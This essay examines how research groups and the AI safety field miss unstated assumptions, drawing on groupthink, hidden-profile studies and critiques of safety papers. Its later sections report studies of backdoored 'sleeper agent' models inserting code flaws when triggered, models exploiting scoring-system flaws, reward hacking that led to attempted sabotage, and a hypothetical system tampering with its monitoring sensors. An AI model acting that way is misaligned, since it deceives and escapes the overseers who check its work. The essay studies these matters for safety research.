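The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term *groupthink* in the early 1970s. The word was already in print, and he chose it because it echoed Orwell's "doublethink". In his 1972 definition, groupthink happens when a close-knit group's "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action".

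*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the causes of groupthink that Janis proposed. He thought it could occur only in a cohesive group, and that other conditions then made it likely. These included isolation from outsiders, similar backgrounds and beliefs, a leader who pushed a favourite option, and no orderly procedure for weighing alternatives. Stress increased the risk, especially after recent failures. Members would then keep their doubts to themselves, believe that everyone agreed, and shield the group from bad news. Janis expected the group's decisions to have several defects, including an incomplete survey of its objectives, which comes close to losing track of the question.

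Janis developed the theory of groupthink from American foreign policy decisions. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, recounts that Janis began with four disasters, including the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and contrasted them with two successes. A theory built from six cases will naturally fit those six. Many later researchers also started from a known disaster and looked for groupthink in it, and Aldag and Fuller point out that people who know a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad.

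Esser and Lindoerfer's 1989 study of the space shuttle Challenger accident coded 88 statements from the official report. Twice as many fitted groupthink as contradicted it, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before the launch. But groups tend to move towards agreement as they near a decision, and the study had no successful launch for comparison, so it cannot show whether this pattern was specific to the failed launch.

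Laboratory experiments have given groupthink theory only partial support. In the eleven that Esser reviewed, cohesion, which Janis had considered essential, made little consistent difference, and in one, members of non-cohesive groups censored themselves more. The best-supported condition was a leader who promoted a preferred solution. Groups with such leaders generally mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer options. Aldag and Fuller object that this is true almost by definition, because closing down discussion reduces it.

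Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the whole groupthink model, and none whose results all agreed with it. The experiments are also a weak test because they used students making hypothetical decisions, in conditions very different from those of a cabinet under threat of war. Aldag later compared groupthink to *el chupacabras*, a legendary creature that people blame for dead livestock and failed crops.

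Clark McCauley reanalyzed the historical cases to ask whether the members of each group had come to believe in the decision or had only gone along with it. In two of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, he found signs that some members had agreed in public but not in private. In the other four, members seemed to have been persuaded. So even where the groupthink label seems right, we can't tell from it whether members sincerely believed what they said or knowingly overclaimed.

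Groupthink probably explains little about the classifier team. The theory is mostly about doubts that members suppress, and nobody on the team had a clear objection to suppress when the question changed.

### Information that only one member has

A group can also fail without any pressure to agree, if each member knows part of the answer and they never combine what they know. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the best option is obvious from all the information combined but looks inferior based on what any one member knows.

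*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a simple example. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good points and six bad ones. Each of three judges knows two of A's good points and all three of its bad ones, but all three of B's good points and only two of its bad ones. All three judges will therefore prefer B until they pool what they know.

In the classic experiment, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students meet in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, the experimenters divided the information so that each member saw only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of his bad ones. They warned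 everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In the condition designed to make one inferior candidate look best to everybody, support for him rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Students in the divided groups also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most of them had known those points from the start.

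Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact that they know, then

P(someone mentions a fact that all four know) = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%,

P(someone mentions a fact that only one knows) = 30%.

The 30% figure is invented, but the gap appears at any value between 0 and 100%. Stasser and Titus proposed a second bias, that people mostly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

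The result has held up much better than groupthink. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report from the same meta-analysis that the share of members' unique information a group pooled correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, while the share of discussion devoted to such information correlated at 0.25. These correlations don't show whether pooling information causes good decisions or whether better groups both pool more and decide better.

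Paying people does not remove the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the inferior option even though the experimenters had given members identical preferences and a financial reward.

Sharing all the facts is not enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals partial information and then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came out. People still hardly ever found the best option, because they judged the new facts by whether they fitted the preference they had already formed. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if their members shared all their information.

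People are also less likely to solve a problem after hearing what others prefer. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of people solved the problem when they didn't know their colleagues' preferences, compared with 28% of those who had heard them. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they did the reverse. Many research meetings begin with somebody saying how well the project is going, which may have a similar effect.

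The classifier team could have had a hidden profile of its own. Suppose only the student remembers the first conversation about hidden goals, only the engineer has noticed that every deceptive label came with an instruction to deceive, and only the postdoc has wondered about role-play. Each reservation seems minor, but together they make up nearly the whole objection. All four team members know about the 96%, so they will discuss that instead.

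Reviewers could have the same difficulty. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel drawn from different specialties, whose members may concentrate on what everyone understands, such as the applicant's track record. Only one specialist on a panel might know that a bridging assumption is doubtful. Adding AI systems to the discussion would not necessarily help, since *HiddenBench* (2025) found that groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also neglect what only one of them knows.

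In these experiments, the experimenter makes sure that the group has the information it needs to find the answer. A research team may not have that information at all, particularly if its members trained in the same place and read the same papers. Most of the studies also involve strangers who meet once. Colleagues who work together for a year have many more chances to mention a doubt, but they also have longer to settle on a shared view.

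### Unexpected results in laboratory meetings

In the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year following four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States, recording their meetings and interviewing their members. He described the results in a 1995 chapter, *How Scientists Really Reason*, and in later papers.

More than half of the scientists' results were unexpected. They usually blamed the method first, for example a contaminated sample or the wrong temperature, and ran the experiment again, which was sensible because experiments often go wrong. When the odd result kept coming back, they began to consider that their hypothesis was at fault, often at a laboratory meeting. The person who had done the experiment tended to interpret the result narrowly, while others at the meeting proposed different explanations and asked what else would follow from them.

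The meetings worked better in some laboratories than in others. In two of the laboratories, the proteins the researchers wanted to measure stuck to a filter. One laboratory had people from several backgrounds, who solved the problem during a meeting by comparing it with problems they had met elsewhere. In the other, everyone was an expert on *E. coli*, and solving it took weeks of trial and error. Dunbar found that laboratories whose members all had similar training drew few analogies, because the members all knew the same things.

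That comparison covers one problem in two laboratories, which must have differed in many other ways. But like the hidden-profile experiments, it suggests that a group gains from its members' different knowledge only if they bring it up. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found something similar among 135 groups of three people. Groups that began by agreeing on an inferior option did worse than groups that began by disagreeing.

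Dunbar's biologists also had an advantage over the classifier team, because their questioning started when an experiment produced a result that nobody had predicted. A substitute problem that is going well rarely produces such a result. The probe's accuracy rose about as the classifier team expected, so the team had nothing odd to explain. If it had tested the probe on a model that was playing a part in a story, it might have had a surprising result to discuss.

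### When a whole field settles too early

Even if everyone on a team shares its framing, the rest of the field might still object. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and later papers, the philosopher Kevin Zollman has used mathematical models to study when a scientific community goes wrong as a group.

In these models, each researcher chooses between two methods. Everyone knows how often the established method works, but nobody is sure whether the new one is better or worse. Researchers use whichever they currently think is better, share their results with the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

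Suppose that the old method works 50% of the time, and that the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. In truth it is the better method. A researcher tries it ten times and has bad luck, with only three successes, which happens to her or worse about 5% of the time. Three successes in ten are less likely if the method is good than if it is bad, by a factor of

(0.4 / 0.6)⁴ = 16/81 ≈ 0.2.

Someone who was 80% confident in the new method had odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Her odds fall to 4 × 16/81 ≈ 0.79 to 1, or 44% confidence, so she goes back to the old method.

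If everyone in the field hears about her result at once, everyone who started at 83% or lower will give up too. Nobody will then be testing the new method, so no further results can correct the mistake. If only her two closest contacts hear of it, the others keep testing, and their luckier results can eventually persuade her to return to the method. Zollman found that communities in which each researcher talked to a few neighbours settled on the better method more often than communities in which everybody talked to everybody, but took longer to do so.

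His best-known illustration is the stomach ulcer. A 1954 study looked for bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients and reported finding none. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers is correct, but researchers largely dropped it until the 1980s.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 with *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They ran the model over a wider range of assumptions and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, that is, when there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. When learning was easier, well-connected communities were about as likely to get the right answer and reached it sooner. The three researchers warned against using the original result to advise real scientists to talk less.

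Work on detecting hidden goals may fall in the difficult part of that range, since few people do it and good data are scarce, but nobody has measured the quantities that would settle this. The models also leave out the swap, because the researchers in them can see whether a method has succeeded at the task. If a field had started counting success at detecting instructed deception as success at detecting hidden goals, more data and more communication would both strengthen the wrong belief.

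In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the small research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar areas whose leading figures had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area. People who had never collaborated with the scientist published about 8% more, and their new papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

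So outsiders seem to have had something valuable to contribute but held back while the leader was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leaders had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. The barrier seems to have been subtler, such as a reluctance to challenge a prominent figure in her own field. The study shows that a leader's presence affects who works on a topic. It cannot show that the leader's circle had mistaken one question for another, since the newcomers may have had good ideas about the same question.

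### What is known about the AI safety community

AI safety research, which includes alignment, has several features that these studies give reason to worry about. One is its small size. In estimates published on the community's own forums, Stephen McAleese put the field at about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. He listed organisations and estimated their staff, so the figures are approximate and depend on who is counted.

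Many newcomers also arrive by the same few routes. The training programme MATS pairs them with established researchers for several months. BlueDot Impact's introductory courses grew out of a single reading list by the researcher Richard Ngo. Much of the discussion takes place on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. People who enter this way learn which problems matter, and which experiments count as progress, from overlapping mentors and texts.

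Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), the very long-term future and human extinction have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They trace this through web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. For example, a prize for papers on a particular risk can both attract people to the field and produce the literature that later entrants cite.

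Ahmed and colleagues interpret the AI safety community's activities as outside critics, and they explain well how a shared framing could spread. They do not compare AI safety with another small field, even though most disciplines also teach newcomers from a standard reading list. They also did not test whether members overlook flaws that outsiders would see.

A more quantitative study, *Mind the Gap!* (Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, 2025), mapped who writes papers with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned more with present harms such as discrimination. Over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Some separation is normal between any two specialties. The figure shows that few people work across both fields, but it does not directly measure the quality of the reasoning in either.

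Other evidence suggests that the community is less uniform than Ahmed and colleagues imply. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the peer-reviewed literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found much work on practical matters, such as making systems robust to unusual inputs, that does not depend on worries about extinction. The field looks more varied when defined by its journals than by its forums.

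Alignment researchers do not seem to have much of the overconfidence that Janis described either. In a 2024 survey by the software company AE Studio, most of the alignment researchers who replied did not think that current research was on track to solve the problem in time. Wentworth's complaint that most of the field works on easy problems appeared on the community's own website, where other members argued with it at length. But a researcher who is pessimistic about the field can still be mistaken about her own project.

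No published study seems to have measured groupthink among AI safety researchers, given them a hidden-profile task, or recorded their meetings as Dunbar did. The claim that their shared background keeps them from noticing swapped problems therefore rests on analogy with students, biologists and simulated scientists. The most direct test would be to give papers like the classifier team's to reviewers from inside and outside the field and count how many in each group ask what the labelled statements have to do with hidden goals. The outside reviewers would need to know machine learning well, because those who cannot follow the method may object for the wrong reasons.

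## Safety papers read for their unstated assumptions

A reader who knows machine learning can look for the gap in a paper like the classifier team's without knowing anything about the team. She writes down what the authors claim about the target problem, and then what they measured, without reusing the claim's wording. Finally, she lists the bridging assumptions, which are everything that must be true for the measurement to support the claim.

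Unstated assumptions are hard to list because an assumption that everyone shares doesn't look like one. It helps to suppose that a paper's result is exactly as reported but its claim is false, and to ask how that could happen, since each answer reveals an assumption that the claim depends on.

### The classifier paper

The classifier team claims progress on detecting hidden goals. It tested whether a probe could tell, from statements about whales or capital cities, if the prompt had asked for deception. The probe was right 96% of the time, but it could be that accurate and still miss every hidden goal. The team is assuming that a probe that detects requested deception will also detect hidden goals.

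| What must be true | How the probe could score 96% if it is false |
|---|---|
| Statements made on instruction are real attempts to deceive | The model was playing a part, and the probe detects role-play |
| The probe responds to the deception | It responds to the instruction to deceive |
| Hiding a goal of one's own looks the same inside the model as deceiving on request | The two leave different patterns, and the data contain only one |
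| A model with a hidden goal must make deceptive statements | It keeps its goal hidden by saying only true things |
| The result carries over to more capable models | The pattern is peculiar to the model the team studied |

The team said it was missing more data, a larger model and the last 4% of accuracy. Only the larger model relates to this table.

### Multiplying the assumptions

Suppose the team thinks each of the five assumptions is probably true and gives each a probability of 0.8. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

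0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So a team that is fairly confident of every step should think it twice as likely as not that the argument fails somewhere.

This calculation can mislead badly. Assumptions about the same model tend to stand or fall together, and the correct product uses the probability of each one *given that the earlier ones hold*. Suppose there is a 70% chance that models represent all deception in one general way. If they do, each assumption has a 95% chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 45% chance. Every assumption taken alone still has a probability of 0.8 (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45), but the chance that all five hold is

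0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.55.

With five assumptions at 0.8 each, the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.8, depending on how they are related.

Even if the probe misses hidden goals, it might help researchers find the parts of a network that handle deception, and so build a better detector. If this second route needs three independent assumptions, each with probability 0.8, it works with probability 0.51, and the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.67 × 0.49 ≈ 0.67.

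A critic can also make any claim look unlikely by cutting it into enough steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, his chance would be about 2%, but he won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who make it forget that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than they thought.

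The list is useful even if the team doesn't multiply the probabilities, because it shows which assumption to test. If the team gave the third assumption a probability of 0.3 and the others 0.8, another month spent on the others would add little.

### When a proxy leaves the effect unchanged

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) state some of these assumptions as equations in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. To learn what a change in training does to a large model, researchers would ideally train it many times with the change and many times without. Nobody can afford that, so they run a cheaper experiment and assume it gives the same answer.

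The quantity they want is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

ψ (psi) is the training recipe, which covers everything the developers control, from the data to the random seeds. The *treatment* a is a change to that recipe, such as adding mathematical texts, and ∅ means no change. The *outcome* y is the property the researchers care about, so y(a) is its value with the change and y(∅) is its value without it. E is the average over repeated runs. The difference, τ (tau), is the effect of the change.

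A prime marks a cheap stand-in. A proxy treatment a′ is construct-valid if

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a′, y; ψ),

and a proxy outcome y′ is construct-valid if

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ).

A proxy is construct-valid only if the effect stays the same when the proxy replaces the real thing. Running the experiment on a smaller model replaces ψ with ψ′, and the effect must stay the same under that change too. König and colleagues call this second requirement *external validity*, because the question is the same and only the model has changed.

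One example comes from privacy research. Researchers want to know how much private data a model leaks after seeing it once among its original training texts. Many instead train a finished model further on the private data for several passes. This makes the model memorise more, so the method overestimates the leak. Developers who believe the figure may sacrifice performance for protection they don't need.

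The equations also show why a correlation is not enough. Blood pressure and deaths may be correlated across untreated patients, but a particular drug could lower blood pressure without saving anyone. The drug would then have a large effect on the proxy, blood pressure, and no effect on the target, deaths.

Read literally, the definition is stricter than many projects need. A proxy that doubled every effect would fail it but still identify the better of two methods. The definition is also more lenient than it looks, because König and colleagues study only what goes wrong when researchers replace the original outcome y, and set aside whether y captures the concept behind it. If the classifier team had defined y as accuracy on its labelled statements, it would have used no proxy and satisfied the equations.

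### Weak models supervising strong ones

Developers train models partly on human ratings, which will become unreliable when models do things that people can't judge. To study this problem before such models existed, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model in place of the human supervisor in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and another copy of it on correct ones, to see how well it could do. Their score is the *performance gap recovered*:

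PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If a weak model gets 60% right, and a strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor comparable to GPT-2, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded confident answers. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to real use.

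The target claim is that people will be able to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Burns and colleagues list two main reasons why their experiment may be easier than that:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they could learn to copy their supervisors' mistakes. GPT-4 had no special practice at imitating small models.
- GPT-4 had read human-level answers to many such questions before the experiment began. A superhuman model may never have seen superhuman answers, and its knowledge may be harder to draw out.

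They say that both could make their results too optimistic. They also tried to test the point about earlier reading with image models that had never seen a classification label, and the strong model still clearly outperformed its weak supervisor. They declared this simplification with unusual care.

Some assumptions get less attention. The researchers say in a footnote that they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks. Nobody supervising a superhuman model will have those answers. Both of their main reasons also concern what a strong model can do, and neither covers a model that has its own goal and behaves well only while its supervisor can check. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) comes somewhat closer by examining cases where the strong model is confidently wrong and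 the weak one cannot tell.

Later work shows how a high score can make a problem look nearly solved when it isn't. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people worked on the problem for seven days with small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then reached 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, took this to suggest that automating such research "is already practical". But the larger of the two models had only 4 billion parameters, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on its production model Claude Sonnet 4. In König and colleagues' notation, the effect under ψ′ differed from the effect under ψ. Even if the method had worked on Claude, a PGR of 0.97 would be little evidence that it works on superhuman models.

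### Models trained to misbehave

The classifier team had no model with a hidden goal to test. Some researchers make one by training a model to misbehave in a known way. They call it a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

What a study has to assume depends on what the researchers conclude. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They asked whether safety training would work *if* a model had learned such a strategy, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment supports the conclusion that safety training can fail, with few further assumptions. But concluding that a detector works on real hidden goals because it caught a planted one requires assuming that planted and naturally acquired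 goals look alike.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, partly by searching the training data. That search could work because the researchers had planted the objective with documents that described those flaws. There might be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident.

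In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers used different methods to install hidden behaviours in 56 models. The models trained on invented documents were easier to catch than the ones trained on examples of the behaviour. This is some evidence that the method of planting affects the detection rate, so the rate may be different for goals that nobody planted.

The best way to address doubts about experiments that plant misbehavior in a model is to plant less of it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, told models how to cheat on coding tasks and then trained them on tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training. The models learned to cheat, and some went on to attempt sabotage, which nobody had trained them to do. The researchers still had to supply the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment only partly showed how misbehavior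 would arise without their help.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats model organisms, honesty tests and probes as proxies, which researchers use because nobody can measure alignment directly. If they misjudge what a result on a proxy implies, the error can be systematic and go undetected.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose 2025 probes are a real counterpart to the classifier team's, were more careful. They stated their assumption that performance on instructed deception carries over to harder cases, and they partly tested it. Despite the high scores, they concluded that the probes were not yet a robust defence. They said less about role-play, which Smith and colleagues later raised as an objection.

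Another unstated assumption concerns how common deception is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their probe to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat replies, and it then caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies. Suppose that in real use 10 replies in 100,000 are deceptive. The probe would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 1,000 honest replies, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The probe may still be useful if another check can sort the alarms with little effort, but not if a person has to investigate each one. The score measures how well the probe separates deceptive replies from honest ones, so the reader has to ask how common each kind will be.

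### Benchmarks that track general capability

Most of the gaps so far concern single experiments, but a whole field can share a gap if it measures progress with the same tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements in capability as advances in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

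They collected results for 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined these into one capability score per model. The score is the model's position along the *first principal component*, the direction along which the results vary most. This direction accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 100%, and opposite rankings would give −100%.

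| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fairness in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
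| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and a similar test, the ACT, correlate at 81.5%.

One of their cases shows how a reasonable metric can do this. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The *Brier score*, for which lower is better, adds a calibration error term to a second term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always claims 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. A researcher who used the Brier score to compare their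 calibration would report an improvement that had not happened. The score can still be a sensible way to compare methods of calibrating a single model.

A benchmark can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, since more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that bigger models alone won't solve. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Their broader conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, goes well beyond their data, which cover only areas with established benchmarks.

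For most of the areas they examined, Ren and colleagues also wrote out plausible arguments for and against treating the area as distinct from capability, and found that such arguments poorly predicted the measured correlation. A list of bridging assumptions made by argument alone is therefore a list of things to test, and its author may be wrong about which of them matter.

Later work has made the picture more complicated. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its headline score, F1, combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with *recall* (the share of unsafe records caught). A model that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

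F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also found that three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came out safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score counts how much of the harmful task the model completed, so a model that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Low capability can't fully explain Llama's result, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on a hard science test but came out as one of the less safe models on AgentHarm. The researchers don't think the disagreement invalidates any of the benchmarks, since each measures a different behaviour, but it does mean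 that none of them measures safety as a whole.

Researchers now state such limits more often. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies and describe a shared problem in which scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

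Stating a limitation takes less work than testing it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, which must use harmless stand-in tasks. Before relying on a stand-in, researchers should show that it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in held-out data. That is a modest bar, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. Checking a tool against a practical task can still change a research agenda, as it did when a Google DeepMind team moved away from sparse autoencoders.

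### Why authors overlook the gaps

It is odd that four people missed the classifier team's assumptions for two months if a stranger can list them in ten minutes. The team may have missed them partly because they felt they already understood the link between the probe and hidden goals.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, cylinder locks and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People may lower their ratings just because they have been tested, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and film plots.

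Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes of this overconfidence. People mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how it works, and they were most overconfident about devices with many visible parts. They also rarely have to give a full explanation. Explanations have no obvious end, so people can't easily tell that theirs is incomplete, whereas they know at once when they can't name a capital city.

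The same conditions exist in a research project. The classifier team could see its labels, layers and accuracy and explain each in detail, but nobody had to write out how a high score on statements about whales would lead to catching a model with a hidden goal. "Hiding a goal involves deception" sounds like a full explanation, but it leaves out the steps in between, as "the handle makes it flush" does for a toilet.

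The participants were explaining zippers and toilets, though, and a researcher knows far more about her own probe. Her knowledge might make the missing step more obvious, or it might add to her feeling that she has already covered it. People who lower their rating also don't always change anything else. When Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated experiments in which people had to explain how political policies work, participants again said they understood the policies less well than they had thought, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

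## Case reports from alignment researchers

Psychologists have rarely studied alignment researchers, but the researchers often try to explain one another's mistakes. In December 2024 John Wentworth posted *The Field of AI Alignment*, which compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

Wentworth takes it "mostly as given" that his colleagues work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter most, and writes that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking, and apologises for being unfair to them. He offers possible explanations for why researchers would work on the wrong problems, but no new evidence that they do.

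### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's main explanation is about who stays in the field. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why it is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob picks debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he stays, and funders who can see the results keep paying him.

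Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second leave the field. After two years, 2 people remain on hard problems (50 × 0.2²) and 32 on easy ones (50 × 0.8²), so 94% of the field is working on easy problems.

Nobody in this example has swapped one problem for another or deceived themselves. Alice judges her own work accurately. Bob could write in every paper that debate might fail with systems much smarter than the judge, and the proportions of researchers working on easy and hard problems would not change. Proof that most of the field works on easy problems would not show what its members believe. Wentworth also grants that, on this explanation, the easy problems could be the right ones.

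He doesn't think selection explains everything, because individual newcomers drift towards easy problems too. In his example, Carol starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. In extreme cases nobody would detect the tampering, so researchers couldn't try a fix, watch it fail and improve it. Carol briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors altogether. For a few seconds she sees nowhere to begin, and she turns back by reflex to something easier.

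On Wentworth's account, a researcher comes up with reasons for working on an easier problem after she has already switched to it. She may say that the hard problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that a partial solution will still be useful, or that her work is meant for near-term systems, which can then help with the hard problem. He thinks that most often she gives no reason. She doesn't think about whether her work bears on the hard problem, and the people around her treat it as useful.

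Only that last Carol has made an unnoticed swap. The others state openly what they are leaving out, and a researcher with good reasons for a declared simplification would write the same sentences. Wentworth tells the cases apart by timing, since Carol found her reason only after she had turned away. An outsider can't observe this, and if Nisbett and Wilson are right about how people explain their own choices, Carol may not be able to either. Wentworth predicts that if someone argues Carol out of one reason, she will promptly find another, but a person who had several good reasons to begin with would also offer another.

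### Ordinary method, or nothing to turn away from

One commenter agreed that some researchers choose problems because they are easier to work on, but thought that Wentworth had mistaken much ordinary good method for flinching. Adding an assumption, for which the commenter cited Polya, and solving an easier version first are both standard techniques. Changing course is normal too, because the path a researcher expects to take almost never works. Redwood Research left interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, partly because explaining enough of a model's workings looked too hard. The commenter approved of that decision, though from outside it could look like Carol's.

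The commenter also thinks that people can stay with a hard problem too long. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who refuses to switch problems may spend years on an irrelevant question. The commenter gives the example of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, which they think once took about 30% of alignment researchers' time. It was prominent partly because of the streetlight effect. As the commenter understands it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believed that several problems needed solving and picked the one it could most easily hire people for.

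The commenter agrees that researchers have to solve the hard version eventually, unless alignment turns out to be easy. The two sides disagree about whether researchers who simplify the problem will ever return to the hard version. Someone could check by following a team's papers for several years and counting how many drop the original simplifying assumption.

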